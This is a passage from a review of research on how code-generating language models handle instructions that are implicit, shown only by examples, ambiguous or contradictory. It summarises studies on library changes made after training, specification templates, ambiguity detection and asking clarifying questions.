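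The format of the rules made no clear difference. Tang wrote them as full sentences, as short phrases, and as a line of coded tags less than a third as long as the sentences. Compliance was 97.0% with sentences, 96.3% with phrases and 97.2% with tags, and the 95% interval for the difference between tags and sentences runs from −2.6 to +2.1 points. This is consistent with SpecFix's success in rewriting descriptions, because SpecFix put into words something that only an example had shown, while all three of Tang's formats already stated the rule outright.

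### Libraries that changed after training

Habit should be especially strong when a model has learned a function that has since changed. For *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries, all released after December 2023. They asked 11 models with 2023 knowledge cutoffs to write short programs using the updated functions. Some functions had new parameters, some were new, and others replaced functions that the library had dropped.

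The prompt contained either a short note about the change or the note and the official documentation. In another condition, the model also had to reason about the change before writing its program and check the program afterwards. Another model judged whether each program used the update at all, even incorrectly. The researchers then ran the programs that used it. The last row of the table is an average calculated from their scores for each model.

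| What the model received | Programs that used the update (%) | Share of those that ran (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short note | 74.6 | 42.6 |
| Note and documentation | 92.9 | 66.4 |
| Note, documentation, and instructions to reason and check | 95.1 | 73.9 |

When the prompt contained only the note, a quarter of the programs didn't reflect the update. Some of these failures probably happened because a sentence or two often can't explain how to call an unfamiliar function. CodeLlama 13B used the recommended replacement for a dropped function 15.6% of the time with the note and 88.9% with the documentation. Its training was the same in both conditions, so a sufficiently detailed prompt overrode whatever habit it had.

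In the last condition, 195 of the 2,970 programs still didn't follow the update. Just under 29% of those, or about 2% of all programs, used the old function, alone or mixed with the new one. The models' tendency to use older functions probably explains some of the other failures too. For example, GPT-4o mini was asked to use a new function called unique_values, but it called the older function "unique" and stored the result in a variable named unique_values.

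Most of the remaining failures were in carrying out the update. Of the 781 programs that used the update and crashed, almost half crashed for reasons unrelated to it, and about a quarter passed the wrong parameters. In one program that Ashik and colleagues print, GPT-4o mini chose the right function but misspelled the option "genz-malik" as "genz-malek".

These two experiments only partly support the wider pattern. Habit can override an explicit instruction, but apart from the two styling rules this was uncommon once the instruction was complete. Habit alone does not easily explain the rule-switching experiment, because Qwen3.8-27B followed the less familiar rule much more reliably when a sentence stated it than when examples showed it, even though the habit was the same both times. Habit seems to have much more influence when the model has to work out the instruction for itself.

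### Requirements that nobody wrote down

If models have particular trouble with what a request leaves implicit, spelling more out should help. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with 72 people who had taken courses in writing software requirements. Each participant used ChatGPT-4o to program one of two short tasks, suggesting meeting times or checking whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests. The task descriptions deliberately left a lot open. There were 24 people in each of three conditions:

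- No specification. Participants prompted ChatGPT however they liked.
- A short template. Participants first wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- A long template. Participants also wrote down what the program must do, what must always be true, what must never happen, edge cases, and how to break ties.

The participants wrote the specifications themselves, so ChatGPT received only what they thought to include. The researchers scored each program on 33 hidden tests. The table gives the mean number of failed tests, then the percentage of tests failed in four of the five categories.

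| | No specification | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failures out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Conditions that must always hold | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Edge cases | 48.2% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Tie-breaking | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

The long template nearly halved the failures, while the short one hardly helped. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The tie-breaking failures disappeared in both groups that wrote specifications, but they were rare to begin with. The short template had no section for tie-breaking, though it asked for the order of the output.

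The difference between the groups is large in the raw scores but less certain in the researchers' adjusted model. That model estimates 52% fewer failures with the long template than with no specification (95% interval 7% to 76%), but the result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This experiment is mostly about missing information. The hidden tests covered "plausible domain rules" as well as the stated task, and ChatGPT couldn't follow rules it hadn't been given. Even in the long-template group, only 60% of the specified elements appeared in the prompts. Filling in a template also makes people think about the problem, which may have improved how they checked and revised the code. Onagh and Nayebi attribute the result to the whole process of writing a specification, including planning and reflection.

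A requirement shown by an example is in the prompt, unlike one that nobody mentioned, even though it isn't stated as a rule. Evidence about whether models follow examples therefore has to come from requests where an example shows a requirement that the written instructions omit.

### Removing the words and leaving the example

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini delete one requirement from each description in HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, then compared how ten models performed on the original and edited versions.

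One HumanEval function should insert a given number between every two neighbouring items of a list. The edited description leaves out where to insert the number. The prompt still includes an example where [1, 2, 3] and the number 4 give [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], so a careful reader can recover the missing rule.

The deletions lowered pass@1 on HumanEval by 11.8 points on average. Strong models lost nearly as much as weak ones, with GPT-5 mini falling from 96.3% to 86.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 95.7% to 86.0%. The researchers don't report how many of the deleted requirements a model could have recovered from the examples, so the drop also includes failures where the prompt no longer contained the necessary information. Still, the drop suggests that examples often fail to make up for a missing sentence.

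On LiveCodeBench, the same kind of deletion lowered scores by only 0.9 points. Akli and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since much of the information in a contest problem appears more than once across its long description, constraints, input and output formats, and worked samples. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because some of the models solved fewer than 10% of the problems, so their scores could not fall much. Some of the deleted lines were also limits on the size of a number, which a correct program may not need.

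For each model, the deletions broke about 39 correct programs and fixed about 29 wrong ones, so the average change was small. In one of the fixed cases, the task was to find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The correct method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path, which gives 2 × 9 − 7 = 11 for the sample in the prompt. With the original prompt, the model wrote a program that subtracted the longest single road instead, giving 2 × 9 − 4 = 14 and contradicting the sample. Without the line that limited the length of each road, the model wrote the correct program.

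They suggest that the limit and a warning about very large numbers in the sample led the model to the wrong shortcut. With only one program per prompt, this effect is hard to distinguish from a chance difference. Either way, the first program was wrong even though the description was precise and the sample agreed with it, so vague wording can't be the only reason models contradict examples.

### Contradictory descriptions

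*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) changed the descriptions more drastically. It used GPT-4 to make HumanEval and MBPP descriptions incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, then gave them to seven models. On HumanEval, GPT-4's own pass@1 fell from 73.8% to 45.1% with incomplete descriptions, 34.8% with ambiguous ones and 6.7% with contradictory ones. Most of the rewritten HumanEval prompts printed in the paper have also lost their examples, which may account for part of the drop.

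The 6.7% score doesn't measure how often the models followed the added instructions, because the researchers scored every program with the benchmark's original tests, even when the description now asked for something else. One contradictory description asks for the length of a string "in string format". A program that returns the text "3" instead of the number 3 follows this instruction but fails the tests. Another description asks for the n smallest items in a dataset and then for only one item. The models may have followed the added instructions quite consistently and still received a low score.

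Measuring how a model ranks two instructions requires a separate test for each. *ImpossibleBench* comes closer to this, and in its tests, rewording the prompt reversed which instruction GPT-5 usually followed.

### Noticing that a request is unclear

A model that can't determine which reading of a description is right could still flag the description as unclear. Larbi and colleagues tested this by having models classify 300 clear and 300 unclear descriptions. The models scored between −0.10 and 0.47 on a correlation measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

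*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied ambiguity on a larger scale with Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 tasks. Each task has four rewritten descriptions: one with an ambiguous word, one with ambiguous grammar, one with an ambiguous phrase, and one that leaves out a detail. One description asks for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list, which leaves open the same choice as the request about repeated connections.

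Rewriting the descriptions to make them ambiguous lowered pass@1 by an average of 7.22 points for six models from 2023 to early 2025. The models also became less consistent. On the HumanEval tasks, two GPT-4 programs for the same description gave different test results 14.1% of the time with the original descriptions and 28.3% with the ambiguous ones. All 20 DeepSeek-V3 programs made the same choice for the request about repeated connections, but ambiguous wording doesn't always lead a model to one default reading.

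Yang and colleagues removed the input-output examples before rewriting the descriptions, so Orchid can't show whether an example would have resolved the ambiguity. It does show that models are poor at recognising when they need one. When models called a description ambiguous, they were right only about half the time. Each ambiguous description had one clear counterpart, so a model that called every description ambiguous would be right just as often.

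Claude 3.5 came close to doing that. It flagged 97% of the HumanEval descriptions that contained an ambiguous word, but its precision of 50.8% implies that it also flagged about 94% of the clear ones. The equivalent figures for GPT-4 are 79% and about 64%. Some of these false alarms may have been justified, because a description that is clear with its examples can be ambiguous without them. Both models explained ambiguities less often than they flagged them. Claude 3.5 offered plausible interpretations or a way to clarify the request for only 60% of the ambiguous HumanEval descriptions, and GPT-4 did so for 44.5%. On 164 tasks from BigCodeBench, the figures were 22% and 19.5%.

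### Asking before writing the program

A model that is asked only whether a description is ambiguous can say yes without giving anything up. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the model choose at each turn between asking one question, which the benchmark answers, and committing to a program. It deletes one to three pieces of necessary information from each of 419 LiveCodeBench tasks. In one of the resulting requests, the program should output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B.

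One of their scores rewards models for asking the important questions early. If hᵢ is 1 when the question at turn i uncovers a new piece of deleted information and 0 otherwise, the score after n turns is

Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1), divided by the highest value possible in n turns.

With two pieces missing, a model that asks one useless question before the two right ones scores about 0.69. But with three pieces missing, a model that asks one good question and stops scores a perfect 1, because the formula compares it only with the best single question. A second score corrects for this by penalising too few or too many questions.

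The models wrote more correct programs when they could ask questions than when they had to work from the ambiguous request alone. They did especially well when the researchers gave them the right questions with the answers. So at least part of their difficulty was finding out what was missing, since they could often use the information once they had it. Models that programmed well didn't always ask good questions, and models were worse at asking questions when a task had more gaps. Extra reasoning improved the code but hardly helped the models identify ambiguities.

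Fang and colleagues explicitly instructed the models to ask if anything was unclear. In ordinary use, without that instruction, models may ask less often.

### Which ability each experiment tests

No experiment isolates any of the four abilities completely, but some come much closer than others.

| Ability | Closest test | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Fang and colleagues count useful questions asked before coding | It tests noticing a gap, which may differ from noticing an instruction |
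| Inferring | Liang and colleagues give the same rule in words and in examples | The model may infer the rule and still prefer its default reading |
| Ranking | Zhong and colleagues make a test contradict the description | The model may treat the test as a clarification |
| Carrying out | Ashik and colleagues run programs that already use the update | Many of the crashes had nothing to do with the update |

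Whether a model noticed an instruction is the hardest thing to measure, because a model that missed a rule can write a similar-looking program to one that noticed the rule and broke it anyway. Tang argues that models can understand a rule and still break it. The main evidence is that models reviewing finished programs misjudged whether the rules had been followed. They were too lenient in 29 cases and too strict in 11. This doesn't show that a model that broke a rule had understood it.

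Together, the experiments support a combination of the two explanations. Habit helps explain why a wrong program is so often the familiar one, but not why a sentence overcomes the habit much more reliably than an example does. The most likely reason for that difference is the extra inference that examples require. The gap is clearest in two Qwen models that had to answer without reasoning first, so it may be smaller in models that work through the examples.

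All of these experiments concern programming, so extending their results to other kinds of instruction is guesswork. Programming has an unusually large stock of standard solutions for a model to fall back on, and an input-output example has one correct result. Someone who shows a model a sample email usually wants something similar in tone or length, and it may be unclear when a reply contradicts the sample.

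The failures are also a poor guide to whether models will respect safety rules. A rule such as "never delete a customer's records" is an explicit prohibition, so it most resembles Tang's bans on certain libraries and styles, where little was at stake. Even there, one model obeyed most of the bans in every run but broke the same one each time.
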